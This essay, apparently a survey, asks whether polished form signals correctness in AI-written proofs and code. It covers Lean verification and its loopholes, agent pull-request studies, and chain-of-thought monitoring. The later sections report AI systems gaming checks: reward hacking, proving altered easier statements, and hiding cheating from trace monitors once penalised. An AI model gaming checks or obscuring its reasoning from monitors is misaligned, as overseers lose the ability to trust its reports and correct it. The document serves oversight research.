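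The confident form appeared in both of the correct proofs and all eight of the wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Ten proofs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but the result matches the invented model that was equally polished whether right or wrong. People outside the team also struggled to tell which proofs were correct. OpenAI entered with a newer internal model and some feedback from human experts, and its chief scientist thought six of the company's ten answers were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six. Many other submissions looked credible at first, and experts needed days to check them properly.

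The models' accuracy has since risen fast. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the February round as an informal experiment that the organisers did not grade, and sets out a stricter test. Expert referees marked four AI systems on ten new problems, and at least one system passed on seven of them. The organisers released the results of another round on 14 October 2026, with five systems, ten problems and a limit of 24 hours. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores:

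| System | Problems right, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

Referees scored proofs from −1 to 1, and a blank scored zero, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. When a system withholds its doubtful proofs, the fact that it offers a proof gives readers a reason for confidence that layout can't.

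Some of the most famous open problems have now been solved too. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof came with some seventeen million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. So nobody can dismiss AI proofs as usually wrong, but people who think good form is easy to imitate need only argue that a wrong proof from the same model would look just as good.

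*SnapJudge* (2026) offers some direct support. It tests three programs that detect AI-written mathematics, each set to mistakenly flag at most one human text in a thousand. They flagged most of the AI proofs that GPT-5.6 had judged correct, only a few percentage points less often than those it had judged incorrect. They flagged none of the human proofs it had judged incorrect. The style they detect is therefore good evidence of who wrote a proof, but says very little about whether the proof is correct. However, a model judged the proofs, and the detectors look for traces of AI authorship, which may not be the features that impress a human reader.

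### Bad emphasis in good proofs

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, suggests that the mismatch arises because generative AI optimises "for the appearance of a satisfactory output", which makes it unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. Companies also have a financial interest in results that are easy to announce. Tao finds the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI proofs close to flawless, but says the writing often covers trivial steps at length and the most original ones only briefly.

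In 2008, Aaronson's eighth sign against a paper was that it wastes a lot of space on standard material. AI systems now write correct proofs with the same fault. A talk abstract in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* concerns OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The proof came with a Lean version, but the speaker found the write-up not especially readable for human mathematicians and planned to offer a "mental map" of it. So Tao's signal now fails in both directions, because wrong proofs can look good and correct ones can have the bad emphasis that used to identify weak mathematicians.

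Polish can also remove the traces that human authors often leave when they struggle with a step, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph obviously rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction", and it shows readers where to slow down. An AI proof may present the hard steps and the routine ones as equally easy, so a referee with one afternoon to read forty pages can't tell which steps to check most carefully.

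### Where form still helps

One reply is that bad form can remain a sign of error even when good form is no longer a sign of correctness. The TeX rule already worked mostly this way, by casting doubt on papers without TeX. Suppose AI raises the share of wrong papers that use TeX from 40% to 95%, while the share of right papers that use it stays at 98%. Seeing TeX then multiplies the odds that a paper is right by only 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Its absence still multiplies them by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so it remains a reason for doubt. But the rule then flags only 5% of wrong papers, instead of 60%.

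Missing form can be more useful when judging a model's own output. If an answer stops halfway through a required template, the model probably ran out of space, and a program can reject the answer without understanding the mathematics. The Unique Games write-up shows why such a filter shouldn't be much stricter, since rejecting everything that is hard to read would exclude some very good proofs.

Several of Aaronson's other signs also still work, mainly because they aren't about form. A paper may contradict a known impossibility result, or its method may also prove something false. A reader has to think about the mathematics to notice either problem. Aaronson thought the slipperiest test, whether the techniques seem too weak for the problem, was often decisive. Applying that test takes an expert, but the quick signs were supposed to save experts' time.

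Another reply is that form and substance are improving together, so readers who trust polished AI work will increasingly be right. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in one area of mathematics, says that recent improvements are perhaps easiest to see in how clear and well organised the writing is, but seem to extend to the mathematics as well. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, says that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major theoretical computer science conferences.

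This is a good reason to put more trust in the better systems, but not in their polish. The five systems in the October test ranged from zero to nine correct, so a reader who knows which system wrote a proof already knows a lot about how likely it is to be right. But a system's reliability is often hard to find out. Tao points out that developers announce successes more readily than failures, and often don't say how many attempts they made or how much human help the system had.

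Even if an AI is usually right, readers still have to find its errors. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once. If, for illustration, 95% of them were right, about 35 would be wrong, and the quality of the writing wouldn't help anyone find them.

### Asking authors to explain their work

A polished paper used to be evidence both that the result was right and that its author understood it. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Hadari and Koberda cite, argues that institutions must now separate the two. Hadari and Koberda ask readers to imagine two identical papers, one written by a person and the other entirely by an AI system. The theorems are equally true and the proofs equally good, but only the person's paper gives much reason to think that somebody understands them. Even that inference was partly a convention, they add, since human authors have always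 been able to produce results by mechanical calculation without much insight.

Some institutions have begun to test understanding directly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors must also give their names, submit at most five papers and agree to have their submissions posted publicly. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. The public list for 2027 has 1,665, slightly above the range the committee had thought reasonable to expect.

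The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says production quality won't count and a plain Zoom recording is fine. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

In Spence's terms, the committee is trying to find a signal that still takes less effort for people who understand their work. Someone who knows a proof well can explain it for half an hour with little preparation, while someone who doesn't has to learn it or memorise a script. But a script can be enough when the talk is recorded, because the speaker can rehearse a model's explanation and nobody can interrupt with a question.

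Tao proposes a stricter rule of thumb, that a result should be published only if its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it. This makes sense if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true could reasonably rely on the proof assistant.

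Employers have similar options. Galdin suggests live interviews and tests for the more valuable jobs, or paying someone to do the first tenth of a project before offering the rest. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts recommends that academic hiring committees read three papers chosen by the applicant and not count the others, as is already common in Europe, so that an applicant gains nothing from a fourth paper, however easily a model could write it.

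These checks all take more of an expert's time than glancing at a page or seeing who wrote it. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on good writing will rely instead on the reputation of the authors and their universities. That would hurt the same researchers whom AI has just helped to write fluent English. STOC has reasons for wanting names on its papers, including that authors should stand behind their work, but the names also make it easier to judge a paper by reputation.

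None of this applies well to work without a human author. A company that uses a model to write code or analyse contracts can ask it to explain what it did, and will get a clear and confident explanation. But the model can produce the explanation about as easily as the work, so the explanation is weak evidence for the same reason.

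## The view that only machine-checked form should count

Since a model's explanation of its own work is weak evidence, some mathematicians want AI proofs written in a language that a proof assistant such as Lean can check. Lean rejects a proof if any step breaks its rules, however well the proof is written.

A check like this helps most when the author has a poor record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right once in a hundred attempts, that every right proof passes the check, and that one wrong proof in 100,000 also passes. The odds that a proof is right start at 1 to 99. Passing the check multiplies them by 100,000, to about 1,010 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. Polished writing would leave the probability at 1% if it were equally common in right and wrong proofs.

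Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argued for formal checking in the 2025 Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. In Riehl's experience, chatbots gave clear arguments that were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research. Every model Riehl asked about one question in category theory wrongly assumed that a fact about ordinary categories also holds for infinite-dimensional ones.

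Riehl compares an AI proof to the letter that Srinivasa Ramanujan, then unknown, sent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. Someone who receives such a letter may have to spend hours on every line to find out whether it is brilliant or nonsense. If the proof were in a suitable formal language, a program could check the logic, and the reader would only have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. Riehl concludes that when accuracy matters, "we should demand that AI-generated proofs are formally verifiable."

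Until recently, few authors could have met that demand. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. So the effort of producing a formal proof is a much weaker objection than it was a year earlier.

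Human proofs would benefit from the same check. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) translated a paper by three mathematicians into Lean without AI help and found many errors and omissions in their argument. Tan repaired them all, but readers of the original had been trusting steps that didn't work as written.

### What Lean checks

The theorem that the two students tried to prove in the introduction, that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is, takes two lines in Lean:

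```
theorem three_dvd (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n ^ 2) : 3 ∣ n :=
  Nat.Prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow Nat.prime_three h
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. The upright bar means "divides", and `h` is a name for the assumption that 3 divides n². The second line is the proof, which applies a theorem from mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Lean handles it roughly like this:

1. The library theorem concerns any whole numbers p, m and k. If p is prime and p divides mᵏ, then p divides m. Lean works out from the context that p is 3, m is n and k is 2.
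2. The theorem needs a proof that 3 is prime. The kernel, the small program at the centre of Lean, confirms that `Nat.prime_three` is one.
3. The theorem also needs a proof that 3 divides n². The kernel confirms that `h` supplies exactly this.
4. The result is therefore a proof that 3 divides n. The kernel compares this with the statement, finds that they match, and accepts the theorem.

The student with the faulty proof went straight from "3 divides n·n" to "3 divides n". In Lean, that amounts to replacing the second line with `h` alone. The kernel would reject this because `h` proves that 3 divides n², not that 3 divides n. Nobody could adapt the correct proof to 4 either, because that would require a proof that 4 is prime.

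The library theorem has its own proof, which the kernel checks in the same way, and so on down to basic definitions and a few axioms. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* proves one of the facts at the bottom, `1 + 1 = 2`, with the single word `rfl`, which means that the two sides are the same once Lean has worked them out from the definitions.

Most long proofs come from automated tools that search for the steps. LambdaClass explains that those tools can be full of bugs without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. This is why the kernel is small. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as having the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

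Readers still need to check what a machine-checked proof assumes. An author can write the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will treat the missing claim as an axiom. Lean's editor puts two blue ticks beside a theorem that it has accepted, but they can appear even when the theorem relies on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore advises readers to print the list of axioms behind a theorem, which should contain only Lean's three standard ones. An author may have a good reason to add others, such as to assume an earlier result that is very hard to formalise. But Rute (2025) told other Lean users in their online forum that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

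The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is sensible even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone, because a developer who rewards a model for passing the check also rewards it for finding any hole in the check. Training would therefore change the hypothetical rate of one wrong proof in 100,000.

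For high-risk cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again, and checks that it proves that statement. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and the isolated environment. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, meaning one that could let it accept a false statement as proved. The manual's list of remaining risks ends with human error in the trusted statement.

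### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the best-known results of 2026 came with two Lean proofs. A 3-SAT problem has n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches, and the task is to find out whether some setting meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that any algorithm's running time must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero.

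AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm that takes time

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

but Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that the Lean proof covers a slightly slower one:

$$2^{O\left(n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

In both formulas the exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any constant c, which is enough for either formula to refute the hypothesis. But only the written argument supports the sharper formula in the paper.

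Somebody had to read the Lean statement to find this out. Szeider did so the day after the announcement, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and judged it a correct statement of the intended result, with the weaker bound. Szeider also worked out that the paper's algorithm saves no time on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, because it tries every possibility on them. The theorem is true and the formal statement is right, but a reader who took "faster algorithm" to mean a faster program would be mistaken.

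Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Both companies' proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. In November an outside programmer, Carlos Toledo, reported further Lean checks that connect the two, though some steps are still in prose. Anthropic warns in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and the company kept the file short so that people could compare it with the paper.

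### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It reads "for all whole numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". But Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. (Including 0 didn't make the students' theorem false, because 0 is a multiple of 3.) Lean accepts the line as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it, so somebody trying to prove it would probably notice the error.

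A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. In other words, however large N is, there is a prime p above N for which p + 2 is prime too. Here are a correct statement and an altered one:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p, p > N ∧ (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2))
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p, p > N → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2))
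```

The only difference is that an "and" has become an arrow. In the second line, p only has to satisfy the condition that *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. The number 0 satisfies this for every N, because 0 is never greater than N and an if-then statement with a false condition is true. The proof takes one line and has nothing to do with primes. Lean would be right to accept it, because it proves the second line as written.

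Models do make this kind of substitution. In a message titled *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warned other engineers that a model may rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Jones didn't estimate how often this happens.

Sometimes the Lean code covers less than readers assume. The Xena post examined OpenAI's October release of more than 700 papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, OpenAI announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the accompanying Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the file covered more. But a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main result" would have been wrong about roughly 13% of the papers with code.

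OpenAI has since retracted three papers from the release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out. If three retractions were scattered at random among all the papers, they would all fall outside the 290 with Lean code about one time in five, and these three may share a single mistake.

Checking the statement can itself be a big job. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in mathlib yet. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

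The post says that by far the best evidence for the statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for some errors. If a definition had left one group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups in, the theorem would be easier to prove, as with the altered twin prime statement, and a proof would be no reassurance.

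The obvious remedy is for people to write the statement themselves. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* does this with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes will be random and not the result of manipulation. For famous problems, the Lean community can provide a statement that many experts have read, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. The thousands of lesser theorems that AI systems now produce will rarely get that attention.

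### Proofs that nobody reads

A Lean proof usually accompanies a paper in ordinary language, and *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that checking the Lean proof does not check the paper. Its main case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI said that Lean had certified the proof, and Scientific American wrote that this "all but guarantees its correctness." Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

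They separate finding any Lean proof of a theorem whose statement somebody has already translated correctly from translating a whole text so that every definition and argument keeps its meaning. An AI system can succeed at the first task by departing from the written proof wherever that proof fails. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve.

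That theorem covers every possible text, so it doesn't prevent an expert from understanding one short statement. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up doesn't need the two proofs to match, provided the Lean statement is right. A student who plans to learn the method from the paper does need them to match, and would be relying on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

Other mathematicians object that a proof should explain something. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that the Partition Principle, a statement in set theory, does not imply the axiom of choice. A set theorist well known for their interest in the problem wrote that they had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to. Some commenters thought this was reason enough to disregard the rest of the set theorist's criticism.

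The commenters chose an odd test, because Lean exists so that people don't have to read the formal proof line by line, and doing so would teach a set theorist very little. The statement is the part worth reading to decide whether the theorem is true. The set theorist may accept that the result is true and still object, as Tao does, that mathematics is incomplete until somebody can explain it.

The ETH papers show that whether a proof is correct and whether people understand it can be very different questions. According to Novaknown, Science magazine described OpenAI's first version as "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt said that nobody understood the papers well enough to tell whether they were correct. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, hadn't checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast".

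One reply is that understanding can come later. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation of ETH appeared about a month after the announcements. It is easier to look for a short proof when you already know that the result is true. A second reply, in *Asking the Right Question* (2026), is that as AI arguments get harder, there won't be enough experts to review them informally. With formal checking, people only have to make sure that the formal statement is the intended theorem. This is a strong reply for anyone who wants to use the theorem, but it doesn't give mathematicians an explanation to read if they want to know *why* the theorem is true.

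### Checks on code

Programmers have used automatic checks for decades. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. In many languages, a type checker also catches errors such as trying to divide a number by a name. Style checkers look for long lines, duplicated text and other patterns programmers have agreed to avoid. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

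*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that a compiler isn't designed to prove that a program is correct. It can only protect properties that somebody has found a way to express. For example, code that handles passwords should take the same time on every input, because otherwise an attacker could learn about the password by timing the code. Most languages give programmers no way to specify this, so for years compilers couldn't preserve it. Trail of Bits has now built an extension that lets compilers do so.

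Tests come closer to checking what the user wants, but they still miss a lot. In a March 2026 experiment, researchers took AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. They asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, whether they would merge each change. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

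Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's merge rate by that figure, so a model has an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The main reasons were that a change didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are failures of correctness, so the result doesn't show that half of the passing changes were wrong.

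The balance between these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. Merge rates also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference is about 4 points a year and could easily be due to chance.

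The models were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. They also had an advantage, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to add tests. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's are much better, so the size of the gap is out of date. But the gap arose because a test covers only the behaviour its author thought to check, which is still the case.

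### What happens in real projects

Several studies from 2026 look at changes that AI agents submitted to real projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They use AIDev, a public collection of such changes, and most of the agents in it date from around 2025.

Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, examined 438 changes meant to tidy up code without altering what it does. Maintainers merged 322 of them, of which 129 introduced new warnings from the style checker Pylint and 27 introduced new warnings from a security checker. Most of the Pylint warnings were about things like long lines. An agent that adds style warnings while tidying code has done part of its job badly, but the maintainers evidently thought the changes were worth merging.

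Merged bug fixes can have worse faults. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran another checker on 1,210 of them and found new issues in 190, or 16%. Nearly all the issues were maintainability problems, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions. Only 48 were bugs, but almost half of those were calls that gave a function the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program when it reaches that line. The study didn't compare these fixes with human ones, so it can't show that agents are worse than people.

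Reviewers' comments give an idea of what matters to them. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,450 comments by theme. These are some of the differences between changes that maintainers merged and ones they rejected:

| Theme | Merged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, share of comments | 13.0% | 10.1% |
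| Style, share of comments | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Testing, share of comments | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Security, share of changes where it was the main theme | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Build settings, share of changes where it was the main theme | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers will spend time on style and documentation once they think the logic is sound, whereas problems with tests or security are more likely to get a change rejected. So style seems to lengthen reviews but rarely decide their outcome. The differences are small, though, and with so many comparisons a few could be due to chance.

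Performance fixes, which are supposed to make a program faster, are particularly hard to test because the slow version usually gives the right answer too. An ordinary test therefore passes both before and after the fix. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes by AI agents and found that only 11% included a test or benchmark of speed. They then ran 30 merged fixes that had changed a test. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three delivered less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

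Maintainers were much more likely to merge a fix from an agent that had done well in the same project before, with acceptance rising from about a third to 70%. They were no more likely to merge a fix that came with tests. As with the AI proofs, the author's record provided information that was missing from the look of the work. But a record of past merges is only as reliable as the maintainers' decisions, and in this sample they had merged quite a few fixes that didn't work.

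Some things that reviewers want have nothing to do with correctness. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. The respondents wanted a clear reason for each change, a limited scope, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. A change may be correct without any of these, and having most of them doesn't rule out faults. An agent can easily write the description and the tests, but it can't promise that somebody will fix bugs in the code later.

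### What a pass guarantees

To see how much each check can guarantee, suppose a programmer wants a function that takes two non-negative whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | A wrong function that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | The code is well formed and returns a whole number | Always return 7 |
| Style checker | The code avoids the patterns on the checker's list | Return the smaller number |
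| A test that 5 and 3 give 5 | The answer is right for 5 and 3 | Return a |
| Lean proof that the result is at least a and at least b | This holds for every pair of numbers | Return a + b |
| Lean proof that the result also equals a or b | The result is the larger number for every pair | None |

The fourth row has the same fault as the altered twin prime statement: the proof is correct, but "at least as large as both" isn't quite what the programmer meant. Adding the missing condition fixes this for every pair of numbers, which no amount of ordinary testing could do. But a missing condition is much harder to spot in a payroll program than in one that picks the larger of two numbers.

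Even the last row covers only the function's result, not how long the function takes, how much memory it uses, or the software that runs it. For example, *who watches the watchers* tested a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, on large numbers of unusual inputs and found a memory error. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run.

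## The view that form is informative only while nobody trains for it

Proof assistants and tests check finished work. An overseer may also want to know how a model produced that work, for example whether it fixed a program or only found a way to pass the tests. The model's reasoning trace is often the best place to look. Some researchers argue that traces will stay useful only if developers don't reward models for writing ones that look good.

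Ordinary RLVR scores only the final answer, so a reasoning trace matters only if it helps the model get that answer right. A student's rough notes are similar. A teacher who finds them can see what the student tried, including the bad ideas. Once the teacher starts grading the notes, the student has a reason to write them for the teacher and do the real thinking elsewhere.

A model can earn a reward for a good-looking trace by behaving better, or by behaving as before and writing something different. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks (an invented figure) and usually mentions it in the trace. Its developer then starts to penalise traces that mention cheating.

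| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model cheats | 10% | 8% |
| Honest work with a clean trace | 99% | 99% |
| Cheating with a clean trace | 20% | 99% |
| All tasks with a clean trace | 91% | 99% |
| Cheating among tasks with a clean trace | 2% | 8% |

Before the penalty, a clean trace multiplied the odds that the model had been honest by about 5. Now it leaves them unchanged, so an overseer who trusts clean traces will be wrong about 8% of them instead of 2%. The penalty still appears to have worked, because the model cheats slightly less and almost every trace is clean.

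### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025, revised that December) sets out the argument in detail. It is by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They want developers to use monitors, automated systems that read a model's trace and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or look into it further.

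They give two reasons to expect traces to be revealing. A model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and it tends to write out its reasoning even on tasks where it doesn't have to.

The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each piece of text through a stack of layers. A layer can use results from the layers below it but can't send its own results back down. The only way to return a result to the bottom of the stack is to write it as text. Suppose a model has 60 layers and can do one step of a calculation in each. If the calculation has 200 steps and each depends on the one before, the model must write down an intermediate result at least three times.

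A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings that other readers would not understand. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models first learn from human text and so tend to reason in writing much as people do. A trace may also be incomplete, since a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. The researchers leave open whether the worst harms require long reasoning, though they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

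A model may write out its reasoning because it needs to, or only because it tends to. The tendency is less dependable, because training could weaken it. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of monitoring's success so far depends on each.

The argument also assumes that models don't tailor their traces to a reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some support for this assumption, because a model that can't easily control its trace will find it hard to tailor one. But this control varies between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its trace very well, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

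### Penalising suspicious reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, studies reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In programming tasks, a monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the model's trace as well as its actions. The monitor was weaker than the model it watched, which is encouraging for the oversight of very capable systems.

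The researchers then trained a model with a lower reward whenever its trace set off the monitor. At first this helped, because the model became more capable and hacked no more than one trained without the penalty. With more training, it still hacked less than the other model, but its traces no longer revealed the hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advises developers against putting strong training pressure on traces.

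The result looks a lot like the invented table, including the modest fall in cheating. But Baker and colleagues had chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on, and the monitor that set the penalty was given only the traces. The experiment shows that a penalty can hide misbehaviour without ending it, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

It also shows why developers may be tempted to put pressure on the traces. Light pressure brought a real improvement, and a developer who sees clean traces can't easily tell when the improvement has stopped being real. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its traces informative, which they call a "monitorability tax".

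Other incentives to shape traces have nothing to do with misbehaviour. A company that shows traces to its users will want them to comply with its content policies, and shorter traces cost less to produce. The company can leave the original trace alone and show users a summary written by another model, but the pressure to cut costs is harder to avoid. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length, which can match the larger model's abilities and is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

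### How rewards for answers affect traces

A developer can influence traces without scoring them. The same weights usually produce both the trace and the answer, so training that changes how a model writes answers may also change how it reasons. Suppose people prefer answers that don't express doubt. A reward model trained on their choices is used to score only the answers, but as "I'm not sure" becomes rarer in the answers, it may become rarer in the traces too. An overseer who reads a confident trace will then learn less from it.

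Korbak and colleagues describe two less direct routes. If the people who rate answers can also see the traces, the traces may influence their ratings, and a reward model will learn those preferences even if it sees only the answers. Developers may also use a monitor to find training tasks that a model can cheat on. If they repair only the tasks the monitor flags, the tasks where the trace showed no sign of cheating will remain. Over several rounds of training, this could favour models with less informative traces. Baker and colleagues had not found evidence of this effect.

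In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because of this indirect pressure. He thinks the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answering, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. If so, a developer could end up training the traces even if no grader sees them.

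### What developers do about traces

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They also ask developers to consider the results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, if traces become less informative during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

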